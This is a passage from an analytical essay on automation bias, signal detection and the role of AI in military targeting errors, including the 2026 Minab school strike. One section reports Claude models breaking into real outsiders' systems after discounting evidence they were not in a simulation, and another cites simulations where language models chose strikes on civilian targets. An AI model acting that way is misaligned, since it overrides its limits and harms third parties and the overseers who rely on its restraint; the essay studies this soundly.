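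Neither measure shows whether the display would protect an airliner. The researchers reported how many critical tracks the officers named, but not how many harmless ones they wrongly treated as dangerous, and a display that only made officers more inclined to see threats could have improved both scores. Warnings and radar illuminations did not become more common, which is some evidence against a general rise in aggression. The officers thought the panel of evidence would help them avoid attacking friendly and neutral aircraft, but the experiment did not test this.

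The teams also talked less when they used the display, mainly because they needed to ask one another for less basic data. Morrison and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it might well have been one on the Vincennes's crowded voice circuit. But less talk also gives a crew fewer chances to catch errors by overhearing them, as the navigators studied by Seifert and Edwin Hutchins did.

After the experiment, the designers refined the display. The new version includes an arrow showing whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, which is close to what Admiral Crowe had asked the Navy to consider for its large screens.

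### Training crews to share the work

Another part of the programme taught crews to coordinate under pressure. Team members learned to notice when a colleague was overloaded, to help them, and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. The tactical action officer periodically stated an assessment of the situation, so the others needed to report only what differed from it.

*Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) reports that this training significantly improved performance in an experiment with 60 officers in teams of five, especially under high stress. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) analysed six teams at the Naval Postgraduate School, including two control teams. Green, a naval officer who had taken part in the experiment, also found that the training worked, but found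 no conclusive effect of stress level.

With only six teams, Green could easily have missed a moderate effect. The "high stress" scenarios may also have been only slightly harder than the others. Participants faced heavy workload and confusing contacts, but they were not under fire. Fogarty's idea that stress distorted the Vincennes crew's perceptions could be right even if heavy workload in a simulator did no measurable harm.

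Regular announcements by a senior officer also affect what everyone expects, so a wrong assessment may stop the others from noticing the differences they are supposed to report. Green's recommendations included guarding against biasing the decision process.

In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to test both remedies together. Eight six-person crews with the new display and the training would face the same scenarios as eight crews with neither. They also planned to track the tactical action officer's eyes. Such a record, which the Vincennes investigators did not have, can show whether an officer with the correct altitude on the screen ever looked at it.

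### Separating judgement from readiness to say "hostile"

The missing count of false alarms in the display experiment matters because an operator can catch more attackers either by getting better at telling them from harmless aircraft or by saying "hostile" more readily, which also mislabels more harmless aircraft. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two kinds of change.

It needs two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of hostile contacts that the operator calls hostile, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless contacts that the operator calls hostile. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

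sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

A larger d′ means that the operator distinguishes the two kinds of contact better. A negative c means that the operator is inclined to say "hostile", and a positive c means that the operator is reluctant to say it. In this invented example, one operator judges 100 attackers and 100 harmless aircraft in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Attackers called hostile | Harmless aircraft called hostile | d′ | c |
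|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watch | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| After a warning of imminent attack | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| With a better display | 93 | 7 | 3.0 | 0 |

The warning and the display raise the hit rate by the same amount, but the warning nearly doubles the false alarms, while the display more than halves them. An experimenter who counted only hits could not distinguish the effect of a useful display from that of a warning that frightened people.

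The best criterion depends on the traffic. Suppose the same operator moves from an exercise in which half the contacts are hostile to a patrol in which one in ten is, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the criterion stays at 0, then 1,000 contacts produce 144 false alarms and 16 missed attackers. The setting that produces the fewest errors is

c = ln(9) / d′ = 2.2 / 2 = 1.1,

where 9 is the number of harmless contacts for each hostile one. At that setting the operator makes only 16 false alarms but misses 54 attackers. A navy that considers a missed attacker much worse than a wrongful shot would choose a lower setting, for the same reason that it would choose a lower threshold for firing.

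People tend to move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after another measure of the criterion. In the patrol example, an operator who moves the criterion only halfway makes about 55 false alarms, more than three times as many as at the best setting.

The same pattern appears when the change is in a machine. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, researchers gave soldiers an aid that pointed out possible targets by day or night. They biased its identifications towards hostile, friendly or neither. The soldiers were better at identifying targets that the aid had pointed out than those it had not, so the aid improved their sensitivity. Their criterion shifted sluggishly with the aid's bias. The study suggests telling operators about any known bias.

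### Telling people how far to trust an aid

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested how knowing an identification aid's reliability affects the way people use it. The 24 participants used a simulated aid for infantry that worked much like IFF, with an interrogator on the rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. The aid labelled any target without a working transponder "unknown". The experimenters varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to call a target hostile more appropriately than those who were not told.

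This supports giving each new watch a list of equipment faults. But operators need more than an average reliability figure, because an aid may be excellent at confirming friends and poor at recognising enemies.

A description of an aid can also change how much people rely on it. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people advice from an imperfect aid during a target detection task. They were more willing to follow the advice when the experimenters described the aid as an expert and it reported high confidence. A learned model's report of "hostile, 0.87" may therefore influence an operator whether or not such scores have proved accurate.

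Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. Both can occur in the same crew, for instance if operators have grown used to ignoring the alarms but believe every label.

People check a machine less when they have too much to do. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies automation bias in time-critical decisions, helped measure how many objects one person can supervise. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, which she wrote with Mitchell and Sheridan, describes a simulation in which people managed 8, 12 or 16 cruise missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16, whether new targets appeared slowly or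 quickly. The participants were supervising the missiles rather than flying them by hand, so supervising was enough to overload them.

That experiment measured overload and did not test whether people accepted wrong advice, but it suggests they might do so because they have fallen behind and have no time to check. More automation may not solve the problem. In preliminary work, military users matching missiles to missions found that a detailed display created too much work. When a graphical display with a search algorithm narrowed their choices, they felt they could not see enough detail to understand the problem fully.

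### West Point cadets and the general public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, directly measured how people respond to right and wrong advice. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022, in Horowitz and Kahn's study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. This comparison group had all attended university and were no older than 25.

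Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, received advice, and could then change the answer. In one of the nine conditions, they received no advice.

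The experimenters varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a printed guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
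| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, out of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change after correct AI advice, out of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from an adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

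The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. The 95 per cent intervals do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public).

The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was labelled well tested. The adviser's testing record made almost no difference among the young members of the public, although it did in the full nine-country sample. The cadets' response was sensible given what they knew, but the label did not predict whether the advice was right, because that was decided by chance. Anyone who can label a system "well tested" can therefore exploit this response to make people trust the system more than they should.

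Participants changed their answers about as often on advice from an AI as on advice from a human analyst. The rates were 6.5 and 6.1 per cent of rounds for cadets and 12.1 and 11.1 per cent for the public, and neither difference was statistically significant. Much of what the study calls automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to accept advice, in which case replacing the algorithm with an analyst would remove little of it. The paper elsewhere gives higher overall rates for changing an answer, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact rates.

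### Why the cadets did better

The experiment randomized the advice participants received, but not whether they had attended West Point. It can therefore establish that wrong advice causes errors, but not that a military education prevents them.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training in decision-making and AI helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. In their attitude survey, cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public but also more worried about its dangers. Cadets were more likely to disagree than agree that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. These attitudes plausibly fit people who would use an AI and still check it.

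Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study had also linked automation bias to experience, in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, where people with a little knowledge are overconfident and those with more judge their own limits better. The cadets scored higher than the public on knowledge of AI, familiarity and experience. But in the comparison of the two groups, AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Being a cadet still predicted this after the researchers controlled for AI background, attitudes, practice scores, age and sex, so the difference between the groups may come from something they did not measure.

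The groups differed in many other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The public took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the study, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

Skill is another possible reason. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. A person who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against this explanation, but five rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

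### What the figure for algorithm aversion counts

Under-trust at first seemed a much bigger problem than over-trust in both groups. The study reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds with AI advice and concludes that people were more likely to dismiss correct advice than accept wrong advice.

The figure is probably far too high. The researchers counted anyone who did not change their answer as having rejected the advice. They describe limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the participant, but their totals suggest otherwise. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so five easier rounds each for 702 people should give

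702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 rounds

with AI advice of any kind, close to the 1,592 in the study. The cadets' total matches in the same way. The 45 per cent therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer, heard the AI agree, and had nothing to change.

The study's count of aversion can be roughly corrected by removing rounds in which the cadets already agreed with the AI. The AI gave correct advice in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258. If the cadets did as well as in practice, they were already right in 77 per cent of these, about 199, and the AI contradicted a wrong answer in the other 59. Of the 229 rounds the study counts as aversion, 199 would then be agreements and only 30 refusals, about half of the 59 opportunities to refuse correct advice. The same calculation for the public gives 304 refusals in 382 opportunities, or 80 per cent.

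These estimates suggest that the published figures could hide that cadets were less averse to AI. They do not establish this, because they would change if people did better or worse than in the practice rounds. To measure aversion properly, researchers would need to count only the rounds in which the AI was right and the participant's first answer was wrong.

Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so the crew of the Vincennes had no machine identification to reject. Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, based on the mistaken claim that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification.

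### From the laboratory to a working crew

The algorithm in the cadet study was wrong about half the time, an error rate no armed force would knowingly accept. Frequent errors give researchers enough mistakes to study, but they also affect what participants can learn about the machine. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found significantly more automation bias when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew whose aid has been right for months may therefore be less prepared for its next mistake than a cadet who has just seen two errors.

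Under-trust also causes more errors when the aid is more accurate. Suppose a crew reviews 1,000 labels, of which 950 are right. If it accepts half of the 50 wrong labels and rejects a tenth of the right ones, over-trust causes 25 errors and under-trust causes 95. The 25 could still matter more if one of them involves an airliner, so a navy would need to know which labels people accept or reject, as well as how many.

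The cadet study could not test errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. It also did not test how advice spreads from person to person. One operator who accepts a false label may tell four others, who then hear it as a colleague's opinion rather than a machine's. The Navy's simulator tests involved several people talking to one another, but some studies of "teams" do not. In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008), each of the 60 command teams had one human member and two software agents. Kahn and colleagues propose team-based laboratory experiments as a next step.

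Real danger is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. In a Virginia Tech study, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition while wearing goggles that dimmed their sight. This was closer to real danger than most experiments get, but no enemy fired back. The cadets received a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the points in a course for taking part. Someone who expects a missile to hit the ship may search the evidence more carefully or may hastily accept the first label, and researchers cannot tell which from a classroom test.

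A test that lasts a few minutes or a day also cannot show how people change over months of duty. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014) lists skill decay among the problems that research on Patriot crews had identified. Hawley's retraining improved such crews' performance, but a unit can lose that gain if it doesn't practice enough or if experienced operators leave. Researchers could measure the loss by running the same simulated contacts with the same crew before, halfway through and at the end of a deployment.

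## Where errors enter when AI models interpret the data

Participants in most of those experiments judged one machine's answer about one object, but an officer at the end of an AI pipeline often sees the output of several models, each working from the previous one's output. A model can process its input correctly and still pass on a false statement from an earlier stage.

| Stage | How an error can enter | Similar case in air defence | Check that could expose it |
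|---|---|---|---|
| Stored records and training data | A record goes out of date, or someone labels an example wrongly | Patriot's overly broad missile criteria | Date of last verification, fresh images |
| Detection | The model misses an object or flags a harmless one | Patriot's false missile track | Tests on known objects in the same conditions |
| Merging of sources | Software joins two objects, splits one, or counts a copied report twice | Track number 4474 | Source and time of every item |
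| Ranking | The score reflects something other than military importance | Hundreds of alerts shown out of 9,000 | A random sample of low-ranked items |
| Language model's summary | The text omits a date or a doubt, or adds an unsupported claim | "Inbound, no IFF" | A link from each statement to its source |
| Operator's screen | An unchecked item looks the same as one that passed a check | Missing IFF replies on the Gettysburg | Separate marks for "checked" and "not checked" |

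Old records are a bigger danger here than on a warship, because a radar keeps measuring an aircraft, while a database entry stays the same until somebody changes it. The label "Naval facility" can be correct when an analyst enters it and wrong years later, even if every sensor and program works properly. If the pipeline uses that entry to draw the map, fill in the target file and write the summary, all three will agree because they share the same source.

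Merging readings from different sensors can make an object disappear from the data. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, imagines a radar that gives a vehicle's speed as 45 miles an hour and a camera that gives 38. A language model could reasonably attribute both readings to one vehicle and the difference to delay and viewing angle. But if there are two vehicles, one of them is missing from the ranking, the summary and the screen, and nobody at those stages has a reason to look for it.

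### Why four flags in five can be wrong

Suppose a model searches satellite images containing 10,000 objects, of which 50 are real targets. It detects 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else:

0.95 × 50 = 47.5 and 0.02 × 9,950 = 199.

| | Real targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 199 | 247 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,751 | 9,753 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

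Only about one in five of the model's flags is correct, even though the model discriminates well. Its sensitivity (d′) is 3.7, higher than that of the hypothetical operator with the better display. The model classifies 98 per cent of the objects correctly, but that figure means little because a program that never flagged anything would score 99.5 per cent.

A language model then summarises the search for a commander: "The system found 247 probable targets. It detects 95 per cent of targets." The second sentence is accurate, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that each flag has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and so expect about 12 mistakes on the list when there are 199.

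The summary omits the false alarm rate and the likely number of real targets. Testing can measure the false alarm rate, but the number of targets is usually an estimate, so a careful summary would give a range. If 500 of the 10,000 objects were real targets, 71 per cent of the flags would be correct, but if only five were, about 2 per cent would be. The model would still produce 200 flags if there were no real targets, so a long list of flags is poor evidence that any are present.

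A reviewer who keeps nine in ten of the real targets and rejects nine in ten of the false ones would cut the 247 flags to about 43 targets and 20 mistakes. But a reviewer who expects only 12 mistakes among the 247 may check just a few. Ranking the flags by score helps only if the model tends to give its mistakes lower scores. If a harmless type of building closely resembles a target, flags on those buildings may rank at the top.

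Published accuracy figures seldom allow this calculation. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 on Palantir's Maven Smart System, the American military's main AI targeting platform. Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. These figures do not separate missed targets from false alarms, and they may be out of date.

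### The strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

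Physical evidence points to an American missile. Just Security reports that a video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval facility next to the school that day, and that experts found the fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. Airwars reports that, as of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guards base.

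Outsiders can examine that evidence, but most of what they know about why American forces aimed at the school comes from unnamed officials and other sources describing databases and inquiries that no outsider can check.

The error reportedly entered through an old database record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says the United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. An analyst recorded the change in 2019. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, adds that the note was in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

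Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, says that senior commanders bypassed a separate set of warnings, in critical databases, that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that these alerts were part of the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets.

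These two reported failures need different remedies. Connecting the databases could have brought the 2019 note to the people choosing targets, but it would not have made a hurried commander act on an alert. Blocking any target with an expired record until someone checked it could have stopped the strike even if nobody found the note.

### What "reliance on AI" meant at Minab

Officials' accounts of the part AI played changed over the year. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. Officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to the Oman Observer's reprint of the report, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion from its own sources, and added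 that reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

By September, American media had reported that Pentagon investigators had named over-reliance on AI as one of the causes. According to 凤凰网, some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only AI as a cause in its headline, but its summary lists old intelligence and cuts in civilian-harm staff alongside reliance on Maven. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

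The accounts are compatible if the error began in the database and Maven passed it on. The officials quoted in March were discussing where the mistake came from, while the later reports also cover why nobody caught it. If Maven did recommend the site, it may have done so because the database listed the site as a naval facility.

The reported reliance on Maven was an error of omission, which the cadet experiment could not test. The Central Command staff reportedly treated the lack of a warning as evidence. If Maven did not check the age of records, it would have given no warning about either new or old ones, so the lack of a warning would not have been evidence of a record's age. The Gettysburg's crew made a similar mistake when they drew a conclusion from missing IFF replies.

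It is unclear how this fits with CNN's report of ignored alerts. The alerts may have been in software other than Maven, or different people may have seen them. Much of the coverage repeats a few original reports from the Times, CNN and the Los Angeles Times, which may rely on some of the same officials, so the number of articles does not settle the question.

The pace of the campaign against Iran gave people less opportunity to catch errors. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That rate does not show how long each review took, because many people worked in parallel and planners probably prepared some targets earlier. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators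 had an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence.

### What Palantir, Anthropic and the Pentagon have said

A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, according to 凤凰网. Outlook India reports that the company also says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir may be right about its contractual duties, but if Central Command staff expected Maven to do a check that Palantir never promised, neither side was doing it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir has since begun to emphasise civilian protection.

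Maven reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The New York Times says that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but The Decoder says that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account shows whether Claude processed the school's record.

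As of 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the inquiry was continuing and that "we never target civilians" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Associated Press (2026) reported in July that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days, although an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

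Members of Congress say an outside general submitted an initial report to Central Command in April. By early July, Cohen reports, nobody had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full review of images and other intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. An official replied that the independent inquiry replaced that review, and that the failures went back years. President Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." A dated copy of the target record, with a list of who opened it and which alerts appeared, could settle several disputed points.

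### Models that received a false account of a test

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The models' false belief came from human testers, who had told them they were in a simulation, when in fact a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which do not include another incident reported by British government testers.

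People introduced the initial error, since "this is a simulation" was false before the models did anything. The misaligned missile launcher near Tehran also had a faulty set-up, which affected everything its operator saw afterwards. But the models had evidence that they were not in a simulation, and by Anthropic's account they gave it too little weight. Securing the connection would have prevented the harm in these tests, but a model that underweights such evidence could make the same mistake elsewhere.

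An invented calculation shows why a model should take even one contrary sign seriously. Suppose the testers' statement makes a simulation 99 times as likely as a real network. The model then finds something that is 20 times as likely on a real network, and the odds of a simulation fall to

99/20 ≈ 5 to 1.

The system is still probably a simulation, but there is now a 17 per cent chance that it belongs to a stranger. Pausing to ask the testers would do little harm, while attacking a real system could do serious damage, so the model should stop even if the probability were much lower. A second independent sign would change the odds to about 4 to 1 that the system is real.

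The factor of 20 may be too high, because test designers try to make simulations realistic, which makes a lifelike detail weaker evidence. Testers therefore have good reason to check the connection from outside rather than rely on the model to notice. The public knows these incidents mainly through Anthropic's assessment of its own models, so an outside review of the records would be useful.

### Agents that choose the evidence

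The models in Anthropic's tests took actions themselves, but an AI agent can also influence a decision a person makes. Davidovic discusses agents that combine a language model with tools and memory. Given a goal in plain language, such as finding which of several trucks holds a hostage, an agent plans the steps, searches the available data, checks the result and tries again if necessary. It may also choose which sensor to use next, which report to rely on and when to consult a human.

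Davidovic argues that an AI agent that selects and analyzes intelligence takes over much of the interpretation, even if a person approves every strike. Current policy proposals call for human judgment in the use of force, which she reads as requiring at least that human judgment help explain why a strike happened. But the selection and analysis of intelligence largely determine which target a commander chooses, so if an agent does that work, the commander's approval explains little.

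Her analogy is a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer handed over the incriminating evidence but left out a video that supported the suspect's alibi. The officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake better than the prosecutor's decision does.

She considers three objections. People exercise judgment when they design and test an agent, but she thinks this is too remote to explain a particular strike, because the agent sets its own intermediate goals and changes its plans. People could also supervise the agent, but its speed and the amount of data would probably force them to rely on another AI tool that must also interpret the data. And a person may make the final decision, but she thinks this does not help if the person sees only what the agent selected.

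Commanders have always depended on other people and machines to select evidence, so the prosecutor analogy proves less than it seems to. The naval radar processor of the 1980s also discarded nearly all its data without human review. But engineers could study the radar's fixed rules, whereas an agent might treat two apparently identical situations differently because of something in its memory. That makes the agent's omissions harder to predict, but the commander's judgment still has value, especially if the commander can look at the original material.

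The reports from Minab also suggest that agents could sometimes improve the selection of evidence. If the reports are accurate, a missing connection between databases hid the 2019 note, and an agent with access to both might have found it. A reviewer would have some chance of noticing an omission if given a list of the sources an agent searched and a random sample of what it rejected.

Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She recommends better testing, some safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how far removed human judgment can be from the outcome. She also worries about a responsibility gap. Her argument is partly about the future. She acknowledges that it is unclear how widely militaries use these agents to combine battlefield data, and that there is no public evidence of one at the centre of Lattice, the Anduril command system she uses as an example.

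### Pfaff's tests for a command system

Davidovic concentrates on the agent. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) instead treats a headquarters as distributed cognition and examines how well its people, data and software, taken together, suit their surroundings. He cites a study of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people using AI did targeting work that had needed many more during the Iraq War. The staff who remain spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it.

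Pfaff argues that past accuracy is a reasonable basis for trusting a model that recognises tanks, because a person can examine the image and check. It is less useful for a model that predicts what an enemy intends, since nobody can verify the answer in time. He therefore proposes three groups of tests:

- Representational fit: whether the system shows current, relevant information in the right amount of detail, including its uncertainty.
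- Inferential fit: whether its explanations account for the evidence, agree with what the staff already know and help a commander act.
- Output and adaptability fit: whether it leads to good decisions and learns from their results.

The school's record would have failed the first group, which calls for up-to-date information, and probably the third, because a correction made in 2019 had not reached the people choosing targets in 2026. But it could have passed part of the second. "Naval facility" agreed with the database and with the base next door, so a test of coherence would have favoured the old label over the analyst's note. Such a test would have had the same weakness with the Vincennes crew's scenario fulfillment, because the story they believed was also coherent.

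For detecting anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the model finds. For the model that searched 10,000 objects, it is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.19 × 0.95 / (0.19 + 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

A model with the two figures reversed would have the same score, but it would miss four targets in five and almost never flag a harmless object. A commander who most wants to avoid hitting a school would much prefer this second model, so staff need to see both figures as well as the score.

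Pfaff offers the tests as a complement to reliability checks. Those checks matter because, in his account, explanations under uncertainty need to keep up with a changing situation more than they need to match "a fixed reality". This is sensible for guesses about an enemy's plans, but whether a building is a school is a fact someone can check. Several of his tests also depend on staff judging how well they understand the situation, and staff who are confident in a false picture may rate the system highly.

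### The objection to saying "AI"

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about military AI lump together systems with little in common, such as those that analyse intelligence, recommend targets, guide weapons, plan supplies or handle paperwork. A criticism of one type may not apply to another, so they want researchers and policymakers to name the particular system and its use.

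A single product can combine several methods. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir's MetaConstellation uses image recognition to find vehicles and buildings, language processing to analyse text, and user-set rules to trigger alerts. People can also query it in plain English. A wrong label from the image model calls for better training data or testing, whereas a badly written alert rule may need only a small edit.

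This objection helps in interpreting the Minab reports, where "over-reliance on AI" could mean accepting an image label, trusting a language model's summary, or expecting a database platform to give a warning. The published details mostly support the third. A more accurate image model would have helped only if somebody had used it to compare recent pictures with the old record.

Secrecy often prevents outsiders from being this precise. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, separates systems that build a picture of the battlefield from those that suggest what to do. He puts Maven in the second group because it uses language models to suggest actions, but his table of contracts lists Maven's use of language models as "inferred". Wood and colleagues also acknowledge that they had to make educated guesses about some classified systems.

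They count one of Davidovic's earlier papers among those that use "AI" imprecisely. Her 2026 argument largely avoids the problem because she limits it to agents built on language models. But some findings apply across systems. The calculation for the 10,000 objects, for example, holds for any detector with those error rates, whether it uses a neural network or handwritten rules.

### Automated searches for the step that failed

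Tracing an error through a team of AI agents can mean reading a long record of messages, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Zhang, Yin and colleagues, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers then tested whether language models could identify both.

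The best method for finding the agent that made the error was right 53.5 per cent of the time, but accuracy in finding the exact step was only 14.2 per cent. Models identified the agent better when they read the whole log at once, and the step better when they read it piece by piece.

Later in 2025, *Abduct, Act, Predict*, by West, Weng and colleagues, improved on this by asking a model to work out why a step went wrong, propose a correction and predict what would have happened next. This method found the faulty step in about 47 per cent of logs from automatically designed teams and 29 per cent of logs from hand-built ones, compared with 17 and 12 per cent for the earlier approach. *AgenTracer*, also from 2025, created training examples by planting faults in successful runs and by replaying failed runs with one step corrected. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably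 understate what current ones can do.

The decisive step can also come after the error enters, as it may have on the Greeneville. If two agents each make a mistake that would ruin the task on its own, correcting only one doesn't save the task, so neither mistake is decisive by this definition. Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility handles that case better.

These tools also search only the log they receive. If a pipeline never queried the system that held the 2019 note, its log might contain reasonable steps based on a false record, and the missing search would not appear in it. An investigator would have to know which other sources existed.

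### How AI pipelines differ from Aegis

Engineers could inspect many of the rules in older air defence software, so the Tornado inquiry could name the criteria that needed tightening. A learned model usually has no single line of code that corresponds to a mistake. Its developers can retrain it on better examples, but this may change its answers to other cases, so they need to retest those too.

AI models can also change quickly. In October 2026 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). To repeat the processing done in February, an investigator would need the old model, its instructions and the database as it stood that day.

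Replacing one model with another can affect the choice of targets. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three models, each playing the nations in a conflict. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. These figures come from older commercial models in a game and do not describe Maven. But they suggest that the Pentagon should compare the old and new models on the same cases before concluding that a replacement made no difference.

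The Vincennes crew had about seven minutes to assess Flight 655, while the Minab record was apparently wrong for at least seven years. Combat stress cannot explain why nobody corrected it before the war, though haste may be why commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings at the end.

An AI pipeline could in principle leave a better record than Aegis did. The Vincennes's tapes missed what the crew said to one another, whereas much of the communication in an AI pipeline is already digital. But a log of only the final recommendation is of little use, because investigators also need the model version, the documents it retrieved, the items it discarded and the screen the operator saw. A model's written explanation is a poor substitute for these records because it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

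Even a complete log is useful only to people who have access to it. In the Minab case, Cohen's sources say that Central Command has let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although others who were still planning strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

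## Who answers for an error made along the chain

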